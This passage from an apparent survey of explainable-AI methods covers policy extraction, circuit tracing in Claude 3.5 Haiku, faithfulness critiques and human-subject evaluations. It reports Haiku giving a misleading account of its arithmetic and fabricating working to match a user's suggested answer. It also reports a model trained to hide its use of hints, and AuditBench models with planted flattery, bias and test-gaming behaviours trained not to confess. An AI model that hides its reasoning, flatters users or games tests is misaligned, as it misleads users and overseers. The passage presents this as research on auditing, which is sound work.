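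Rudin's argument is most convincing when a decision affects one person and an equally accurate readable model exists, and less so when no such model is available. In Craven and Shavlik's heart disease test, the network was 13.5 percentage points more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned from the same data. The tree extracted from the network closed most of that gap, which suggests that a surrogate could also be used in place of the original model.

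### Extracting a policy that people can check

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) extracts decision trees from networks that play games or control machines. Such a network computes a *policy*, a rule that selects an action in every situation. Policies are harder to imitate than classifiers because one wrong move by the tree can lead to situations that the network never reaches, so the tree has no examples of them. An earlier method, DAGGER, lets the current tree play, records the situations that arise, labels each with the action the network would choose, and retrains the tree on everything collected so far.

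DAGGER treats all mistakes as equally bad. The new algorithm, VIPER, gives each situation s a weight:

w(s) = V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total future reward if the network keeps playing. Q(s, a) is the total if the player first takes action a and the network then takes over. The weight is therefore the reward lost by making the worst possible move. In Pong, a video game like table tennis, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. VIPER picks training examples in proportion to their weights, so the tree is most accurate where mistakes can lose the most reward.

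| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes in smallest VIPER tree | Nodes in smallest DAGGER tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point required six times as many nodes. The network played from screen images, but the tree received seven numbers, such as the position and speed of the ball, so it can't show how the network interprets an image.

In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in trials. Using an automatic checker, Bastani and colleagues found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so the tree would have been a misleading explanation of it in just the way Rudin describes. But the tree had an advantage as a replacement for the network, because they could repair it with one extra node and then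 prove, in under five seconds, that it never loses. They had no way to rule out other faults in the network.

A tree that a computer can check may still be too large for a person to read. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned slightly less reward than the network it was extracted from. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't follow the computation of a deep VIPER tree. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

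Large language models are harder to approximate this way, because their inputs are texts of any length rather than a fixed list of measurements. The decision trees that ProxySPEX fits cover only variations on a single text. To explain more of what such a model does, researchers have built networks that replace some of its internal parts.

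## Three families combined: tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers

When a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a language model may answer "Austin" because it combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it may be repeating a sentence from its training data. Removing words from the question can't show which happened. "Dallas" and "capital" would probably matter either way, and this method can't measure the influence of "Texas" because the word isn't in the question.

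In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on a method for finding such hidden steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

The method combines three families. Researchers train a readable substitute for part of the network, which is model extraction. They use gradients to compute how strongly each unit of the substitute influences the others. Then they change the activity of those units inside the original model and check the effect on its answer, which is perturbation applied to the network instead of its input.

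### A substitute for one kind of layer

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of the text, and its layers add to these lists one after another. *Attention* layers copy information from one token's position to another, for instance from "Dallas" to the end of the question. *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) layers consist of ordinary nodes and process the information at each position separately.

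A sparse autoencoder finds readable latents at one point in the model but doesn't show how the model computes one set of latents from another. A *transcoder* learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, again with only a few latents active at once. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders' latents at least as interpretable as those of sparse autoencoders.

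Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Let x_ℓ be the numbers that latents read at layer ℓ, and y_ℓ the output of the original MLP layer. The latents' activity a_ℓ and the reconstructed output ŷ_ℓ are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a₁ + D_{2→ℓ} a₂ + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

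E and D contain the weights that training adjusts, and JumpReLU outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ a_{ℓ,i})

As with a sparse autoencoder, the two terms penalise reconstruction error and active latents. The vector d_{ℓ,i} lists all the output weights of latent i, and λ and c are constants. Since tanh never exceeds 1, a strongly active latent adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one.

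The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active for an average token. It was harder to train than the COMPAS surrogates because it had to match the output of every MLP layer, not just the final answer.

### From latents to an attribution graph

To study one prompt, the researchers replace the MLP layers with the transcoder and correct its error at each layer, so that the final output matches Haiku's exactly. They also keep the values from that prompt for the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and for the factors that rescale the numbers between layers.

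With these parts fixed, one latent affects the input of another in a strictly linear way. The influence of a source latent s on a target latent t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activity of the source and w(s→t) is the gradient of the target's input with respect to that activity. A single backward pass from the target gives all the influences on it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a latent for saying "Austin" receives input from a "Texas" latent with activity 4 and weight 0.5, and from a "say a capital" latent with activity 3 and weight 0.4. A correction contributes −0.2, so the total is 2 + 1.2 − 0.2 = 3. Integrated gradients has to average over many steps to make its attributions add up. Here the gradient is the same everywhere, so the attributions add up without averaging, but the result applies only to this prompt.

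An *attribution graph* is a diagram that shows these influences as arrows between points. Each prompt token, active latent, correction (or *error term*) and likely next token has its own point. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. An automatic procedure removes the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the points and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

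Hundreds of points can remain, so researchers examine the texts that activate each latent and group similar latents by hand. For example, when a model had to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group", three latents responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Ameisen and colleagues grouped them because only the initial D mattered.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. The two paths meet at latents for saying "Austin". A direct arrow also runs from Dallas to Austin, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

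They then tested the graph on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but left the "say a capital" latents largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" latents made Haiku continue with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the model's representation of Texas with that of California. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which latents represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". If the model had only been repeating a memorised sentence about Dallas, swapping the latents should not have produced California's capital.

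Some of the other test results are less informative than they look. When a latent is suppressed, a drop in the latent directly after it is nearly guaranteed, because the same fixed weights produce both the arrow between them and the drop. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's answer.

The changes also had to be large. "Suppressing" a latent usually meant setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, because setting it to zero often didn't change the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their latents capture only part of each mechanism. The swap therefore shows that the state latents can determine the answer, but not how much of the original answer came from them rather than from the shortcut.

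The method can also reveal steps that researchers did not expect. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the team set out to show that Haiku does not plan its rhymes. They gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku's next line ended in "rabbit". But latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before that line began, and when the team suppressed the "rabbit" latents, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit".

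In a test on 25 other poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated the latents for a chosen word at the same point, and 70% of the lines ended in that word. They found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the transcoder lacks the right latents.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. Its graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum: latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a latent for sums near 92. The other determines the last digit: a latent for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to latents for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

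When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Haiku answered 91, so the description is only approximate.

The "6 plus 9" latent is also active outside explicit sums, such as when Haiku has to supply the year, 1995, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding, so the last digits being added are again 6 and 9. Replacing the latent with one for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year to 1998.

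When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same latents and the same two parallel paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its way of adding developed separately during training.

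The graph may not give the best description of the calculation either. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry-like operations. In a joint report by five organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors acknowledge that transcoders can "shatter" such a structure into separate lookup rules. Neither account resembles carrying the 1, so doubt about the graph does not support Haiku's own explanation.

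A wrong explanation matters more when it hides the source of an answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but the graph showed that it got this figure by dividing the user's answer by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's written working changed to match. When the problem instead used the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate, the user's answer did not affect the result.

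In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained a small open-weight model to conceal its use of hints in this way. The model answered 98% of multiple-choice questions correctly with a hint and 38% without one, but it never mentioned the hint in its written reasoning.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

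One reason is that the substitute is far from exact. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer research model with its largest transcoder, this time without corrections. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They excluded tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

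Rudin's objection to surrogates applies fairly strongly to a substitute that differs from the original half the time. Error terms correct the substitute's output, but nobody can interpret them or trace what caused them. In one graph for the research model, only 61% of the influence on the answer led back to the words of the prompt, and the rest came from error terms. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, nearly all the points on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what led to the refusal.

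Sometimes an answer depends on a latent being inactive, and an ordinary graph omits inactive latents. Some of Haiku's latents represent being unable to answer. These are active by default, but latents for familiar names suppress them. Haiku can therefore say which sport Michael Jordan plays, but it declines to answer when asked about the invented "Michael Batkin". The researchers found the suppressed latents by comparing the Jordan and Batkin prompts.

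According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person reading a graph can often spot the key mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, but testing it can take longer. Anthropic says the work takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words, while the written reasoning of modern models can run to thousands of words.

Training the transcoder also takes a lot of computation, although the same transcoder can be used for any number of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one on a single H100, a high-end AI processor, would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

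### Explaining attention

Because the attention patterns are held fixed, the graph does not show why the model drew on one word and not another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that Haiku copied the name from earlier in the text, but not how it selected that word. When Haiku chooses option B in a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph links the answer to the letter B in the list of options, but does not show how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues describe the graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases.

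Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap four months later. Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which choose separately where to draw information from. A head gives every earlier position a score, based on the numbers x_q at the position that receives information and x_k at the one that might supply it:

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

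W contains the head's weights. If each x is approximately a sum of latent directions dᵢ, multiplied by their activities fᵢ, the score becomes

score ≈ Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ(q) fⱼ(k) × (dᵢᵀ W dⱼ)

plus terms for constants and errors. Each term belongs to a pair of latents, so researchers can list the pairs that raised the score most.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads scored "Sally" highly partly because a latent there marks the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed that latent in those heads, Haiku gave generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads gave higher scores to positions with active "correct answer" latents, and moving that activity to another option shifted Haiku's choice. But error terms hid most of how those latents became active.

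In another example, Haiku confirmed that a banana is yellow using some heads that responded when the colour suited the fruit and others that responded when it didn't. Changing which heads were active could switch the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with "yellow", but it did not appear to do so.

However, to keep track of individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders at every layer. As a result, influences that pass through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so the gradients may hold only for very small changes. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head did not attend to the other positions. In 2026, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still described the field as lacking tools to explain why a model attends to a particular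 token.

### Open tools and other models

Outsiders can't repeat the Haiku experiments, because Anthropic has not published the model's weights. In May 2025 Anthropic released a software library that produces attribution graphs for open-weight models. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes the library. Anyone can also make graphs on the website Neuronpedia without their own hardware.

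In their joint report, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors count more than 7,000 graphs made on the site. By then, several groups had reproduced many of the original findings, although the mechanisms in small models were often less striking than those in Haiku. The co-authors also stress that each graph describes a single run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general.

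Researchers have since extended the method beyond ordinary language models. *DifFRACT* (2026) applies it to image generators, and *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traces only what differs between a language model and a version of it trained to reason. Progress in reducing the human labour has been slower. Ameisen and colleagues had found no automatic way of grouping latents that covered all their cases. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic method that reduces the work, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

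### Does the substitute take the same steps?

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) warns that a transcoder may reproduce a layer's output but compute it differently, just as the two banks' programs combined the arrears in different ways.

Ameisen and colleagues looked for such differences by making the same change in the original research model and in its corrected substitute. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. The agreement weakened with each further layer. In a separate test on 20 prompts, they switched off latents one by one and measured the effect on later latents. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. The graphs are therefore fairly trustworthy for arrows between nearby latents but much less so for long chains of arrows.

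In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* made a more specific criticism, using a small network built to carry out a known two-step calculation. The network takes two pairs of yes-or-no inputs. Its first layer checks whether the inputs within each pair differ, and its second layer checks whether this is true of both pairs. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer latents. Its first-layer latents responded to whole combinations of inputs and supplied the final answer directly.

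The training penalty encourages this shortcut. Letting an active latent contribute to later layers adds little to the penalty, while activating another latent adds more. A real model, Gemma 2, shows signs of the same tendency. Graphs from a cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly everything to the first two layers, while graphs from separate transcoders for each layer spread the contributions fairly evenly.

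Because the transcoder's training favours merging steps, the separate Texas step in the Dallas graph is unlikely to be an artefact, and the swap with California supports it independently. The direct arrow from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, since it could be a real shortcut in Haiku or two steps that the transcoder merged.

The same reasoning limits what an auditor can conclude from a step missing from a graph. Lindsey and colleagues see the method as a possible way to check models for deception or hidden goals, but they warn that it could easily miss the computation that matters. They say that finding nothing wrong would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

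## Tests in which the right explanation is known

Heatmaps, Shapley values and surrogates are as hard to check as attribution graphs, because checking any explanation requires knowing the true reason for the output. The only complete account of that reason is the model's own computation, which is too long for anyone to follow.

Researchers can build the data or the model so that they know what the output depends on, then check whether an explanation method finds it. They can also test whether people do a task, such as spotting the model's mistakes, better with an explanation than without one. Researchers can use both kinds of test to compare methods from different families on the same task.

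### Synthetic birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. A computer draws every picture, so it can leave out a part such as the beak and change nothing else. The researchers trained image classifiers on 50,000 of these pictures and tested explanations on another 500.

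Covering part of an ordinary photograph produces an image unlike those the network was trained on, and the network's score may fall for that reason alone. Hesse and colleagues avoided this problem by also removing random parts from birds in the training pictures. Because the networks had been trained on some birds without beaks, a lower score reflected the missing beak itself.

To compare different kinds of explanation, they converted each one into a score for every body part, for example by adding up a heatmap's values inside the beak. They then graded the explanations from 0 to 1 on three criteria:

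- **Completeness:** the parts marked as important should be enough to produce the same answer, removing them should change it, and irrelevant parts should stay unmarked.
- **Correctness:** the explanation should rank the parts in the same order as the drops in the model's score when each part is missing.
- **Contrastivity:** explanations for two different species should each highlight the parts that belong to that species.

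The formula for correctness is

correctness = ½ + ½ × average ρ

where ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose that removing the beak, wings and tail lowers the score by 5, 3 and 1, while a heatmap gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The heatmap has the beak in the right place but swaps the other two, so ρ is 0.5 and correctness is 0.75. A random order would average 0.5, so a correctness score of 0.55 is poor. Guessing also gives 0.5 on contrastivity.

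Most of the results below are for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, or for models based on it. BagNet has its own design.

| Method | Source of the explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| RISE | Perturbation | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| LIME | Perturbation | 0.86 | – | – |
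| BagNet | Architecture | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| B-cos network | Architecture | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| ProtoPNet | Architecture | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

RISE repeatedly covers random areas of the image and combines the results. LIME has no scores for the last two criteria because Hesse and colleagues used a version that only marks areas as important or unimportant. Their overall average counts the missing scores as zero, which makes LIME look much worse than it is.

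Two models with built-in explanations, BagNet and ProtoPNet, came first and last respectively. BagNet judges small patches of the image separately and adds up the evidence, so a heatmap can represent its calculation well. ProtoPNet matches areas of the image to examples stored during training. Its correctness score of 0.24 means its ranking of the parts tended towards the reverse of the true order. When Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 of its matches, only 510 linked an area to an example showing the same body part, and about a quarter of the areas contained no body part at all.

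The ranking of the other methods depended on the network. Averaged over the three criteria, Grad-CAM scored 0.86 on VGG16, an older convolutional network, just ahead of integrated gradients at 0.85. Grad-CAM scored only 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on an image transformer, while integrated gradients stayed above 0.80 on both.

Correctness was the weak point of every method. The best score for any combination of method and network was 0.79, which corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. The low scores may be partly due to the measure, which in effect occludes one body part at a time and so has the same weakness as occlusion. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, a heatmap that highlights both gets a lower score. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes each part contributes separately.

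### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

People often want an explanation because a network may be relying on something it shouldn't, like the copyright tag on the horse photographs. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted such shortcuts. One task was to estimate children's age group from X-rays of their hands. They added a hospital tag to all the X-rays from the pre-puberty group, and the network learned to choose that group whenever the tag was present. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as shortcuts, and repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

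For X-rays with a tag, the ideal heatmap for this network highlights only the tag. The table shows how closely the heatmaps from four gradient methods matched that ideal on the hand X-rays, where 1 means identical. It also shows their scores for a second network that ignored the tag, where a high score is a false alarm.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
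|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network didn't. Guided backpropagation had the highest figure in both rows, which fits the earlier finding that its maps hardly change when a network's weights are random. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

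Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, where a heatmap has no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on such X-rays and concluded that the maps would not reveal the shortcut. The figures alone don't establish this, because the maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 apart from guided backpropagation. But an engineer usually has just one network to examine, and maps can also differ between two networks with no planted shortcut, as they did on the chest X-rays.

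A study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, gives better evidence. The participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, a list of the most influential training images, or TCAV scores. TCAV measures how much a concept that the user defines with example images affects an output. A control condition showed only the classifier's predictions.

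When the classifier relied on a shortcut and nobody had warned the participants, the median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each kind of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. The list of training images made people just as hesitant about a sound classifier, so it didn't help them tell a sound classifier from a faulty one. Among participants who knew about possible shortcuts, only those with TCAV rejected the faulty classifier, with a median rating of 2.

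*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. However, even if the explanations of sound and faulty networks differ measurably, a person with only one network might not notice anything wrong.

### Planted triggers in an image classifier

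Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a classifier to give specific wrong answers in response to 12 triggers. For example, adding a smiley face to any photograph made the classifier answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Four triggers were small pictures like the smiley face, four were everyday objects such as a fork, and four were visual styles applied to the whole image.

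The first test of 16 attribution methods was generous, because the images already contained one of the small pictures that served as triggers. A good heatmap should highlight the trigger. The baseline was an edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were modestly better on average: the plain gradient, LIME, one way of estimating Shapley values, and two simple methods that remove or shuffle features. Five of the six perturbation methods therefore beat the edge detector on average, compared with only one of the ten gradient methods.

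The test suits occlusion well because the trigger is a compact square and occlusion covers compact areas. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to perform poorly on very small features, very large ones and combinations of features. Their score also compares a heatmap with a solid square, which probably penalises the speckled maps that many gradient methods produce. The poor results still matter in practice, since a user has to recognise the trigger in the map.

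Attribution methods can't find a trigger that is missing from the user's images. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine tools that create or select pictures likely to make the network give the wrong answer. Some were versions of node visualisation. Others, taken from research on fooling classifiers, search for a patch that pushes the network towards a chosen category. In ten surveys of 100 people each, participants saw a tool's pictures and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

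No single tool led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked on the visual styles. Two of the patch-making tools and one that selects real photographs were among the best. Pictures generated for the output node of the wrong category also worked well when generated one way, but badly when generated another. Pictures of individual nodes inside the network were less useful, probably because several nodes together recognise a trigger. Showing people the pictures from all nine tools gave the best result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

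Planted triggers create unusually strong links between a feature and an answer. Casper and colleagues note that real faults may therefore be much harder to find.

### Can people tell when the model is wrong?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations from different families on 950 people, most of whom had little experience of machine learning. The methods included Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, a decision tree that branches on whether an image contains something similar to a stored example. Each test of one method on one task had 50 participants.

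One task showed a single answer from the model with its explanation, and participants judged whether the answer was correct. Another showed four possible answers, each with its explanation, and participants had to pick the correct one. The researchers left out the names of the categories so that people had to rely on the explanations. These are the results for photographs of real birds:

| Result | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
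|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers that people accepted | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Right choice among four, model correct | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Right choice among four, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

Participants believed most of the model's wrong answers. When correct and wrong answers were weighted equally, their accuracy on the first task was about 52% to 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. ProtoPNet and BagNet did best on this measure, and Grad-CAM was close to guessing. When participants chose among four answers, where guessing gives 25%, Grad-CAM was clearly ahead as long as the model was right. When the model was wrong, which is when users most need help, participants did little better than chance.

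BagNet shows that a faithful explanation can still be hard to use. The model predicts the category whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so picking the reddest of the four maps should reveal its prediction. Participants identified the prediction only 50.4% of the time, even on images that the model had classified correctly, because the four maps looked too similar.

ProtoTree's poor result came from its comparisons with stored examples. People's ratings of how similar two image areas looked had a correlation of only 0.06 with the model's similarity scores. Confusion about decision trees doesn't explain the result, since participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple tree correctly.

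*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the study by Kim and colleagues was unfair to part-prototype models. Kim and colleagues hid the scores that show how strongly each example matched, grouped the examples in a way the models do not, and had people rate vague qualities on a fine scale. They made these simplifications because the full explanations overwhelmed people in trial runs. ProtoTree's complete tree has 511 questions, and participants answered only the last two on each path. The results therefore apply to simplified explanations, although full explanations that people couldn't follow would hardly have helped them more.

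Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would switch to a model without explanations only if it was 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones such as driving. Since the explanations rarely helped them catch mistakes, this preference is a poor guide to how useful explanations are.

### Predicting the model's next answer

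Someone who has learned how a model works should be able to predict its answers to new inputs. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,150 people, about 720 of whom passed the checks for attention and effort. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the model's answers and heatmaps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps. There were always two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

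The images came from three tasks. In the first, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier distinguished two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart. The third used photographs of two kinds of fox, half of which the classifier had misclassified. The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer in the final round.

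| What people saw while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Answers and a map unrelated to the classifier | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Plain gradient | 73.3% | 82.4% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |

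Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant improvement on the dogs and wolves, while the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients did so on the leaves. No method helped with the foxes. Grad-CAM's coarse maps are enough to show that a classifier is using snow, but showing fine details such as leaf veins probably requires a sharper map.

To look for a reason, Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness by deleting the most important pixels and recording how far the classifier's score fell. More faithful maps were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted areas looked in the two categories. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people learn that the classifier uses the ears but not what about the ears matters.

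These results weaken the case for choosing methods by automatic scores alone. Kim and colleagues similarly found that scores for how well a Grad-CAM heatmap covered the object had almost no relation to people's confidence in the answer.

### Language models with planted behaviours

By 2026, researchers could run such tests on large language models, with an AI agent in place of the human participants. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 unusual behaviours. Some flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some criticise AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

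The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. Another language model checked whether any of the guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continues as plain text. Two other tools that also generate many different inputs reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three use only inputs and outputs, although they vary whole prompts instead of measuring the effect of each word.

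Five tools used the models' internals. They included sparse autoencoders and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On one group of 14 models, which had learned their behaviours from written descriptions, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the half of the 56 models with the most thorough training against confessing, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

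Sparse autoencoders added little overall but made a large difference for one model, which was hostile to AI regulation. The agent noticed this hostility in one of 16 attempts without them and in eight with them, because seeing latents related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about specific laws. It succeeded more often with other tools, 14 times with activation oracles and 15 times with each of two tools that generate inputs.

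The success rates depend on both what a tool revealed and how well the agent used it. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing answers that fit only the tests. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue, latents for the format of competition programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might have followed up the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect such gaps to narrow as agents improve.

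The comparison may also favour tools that generate text. The best one worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which are plain text. On the group of models hardest to investigate, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Behaviours that arise by themselves in training may be even harder to find than these, which came from short training for a single purpose that changes only a small part of a model.

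### Do explanations improve decisions?

Outside the laboratory, people usually see an explanation together with the AI's advice and then make their own decision. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of many studies of this use. The version published in 2026 covers 4,589 participants. On average, people made better decisions with explained AI advice than with no AI, but adding explanations to the advice improved their decisions little. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger benefits, so the true gain may be smaller than the average.

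An average can hide large differences between tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments and finds that all three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive text. They helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because the explanations contained hardly any useful information that the readers didn't already have.

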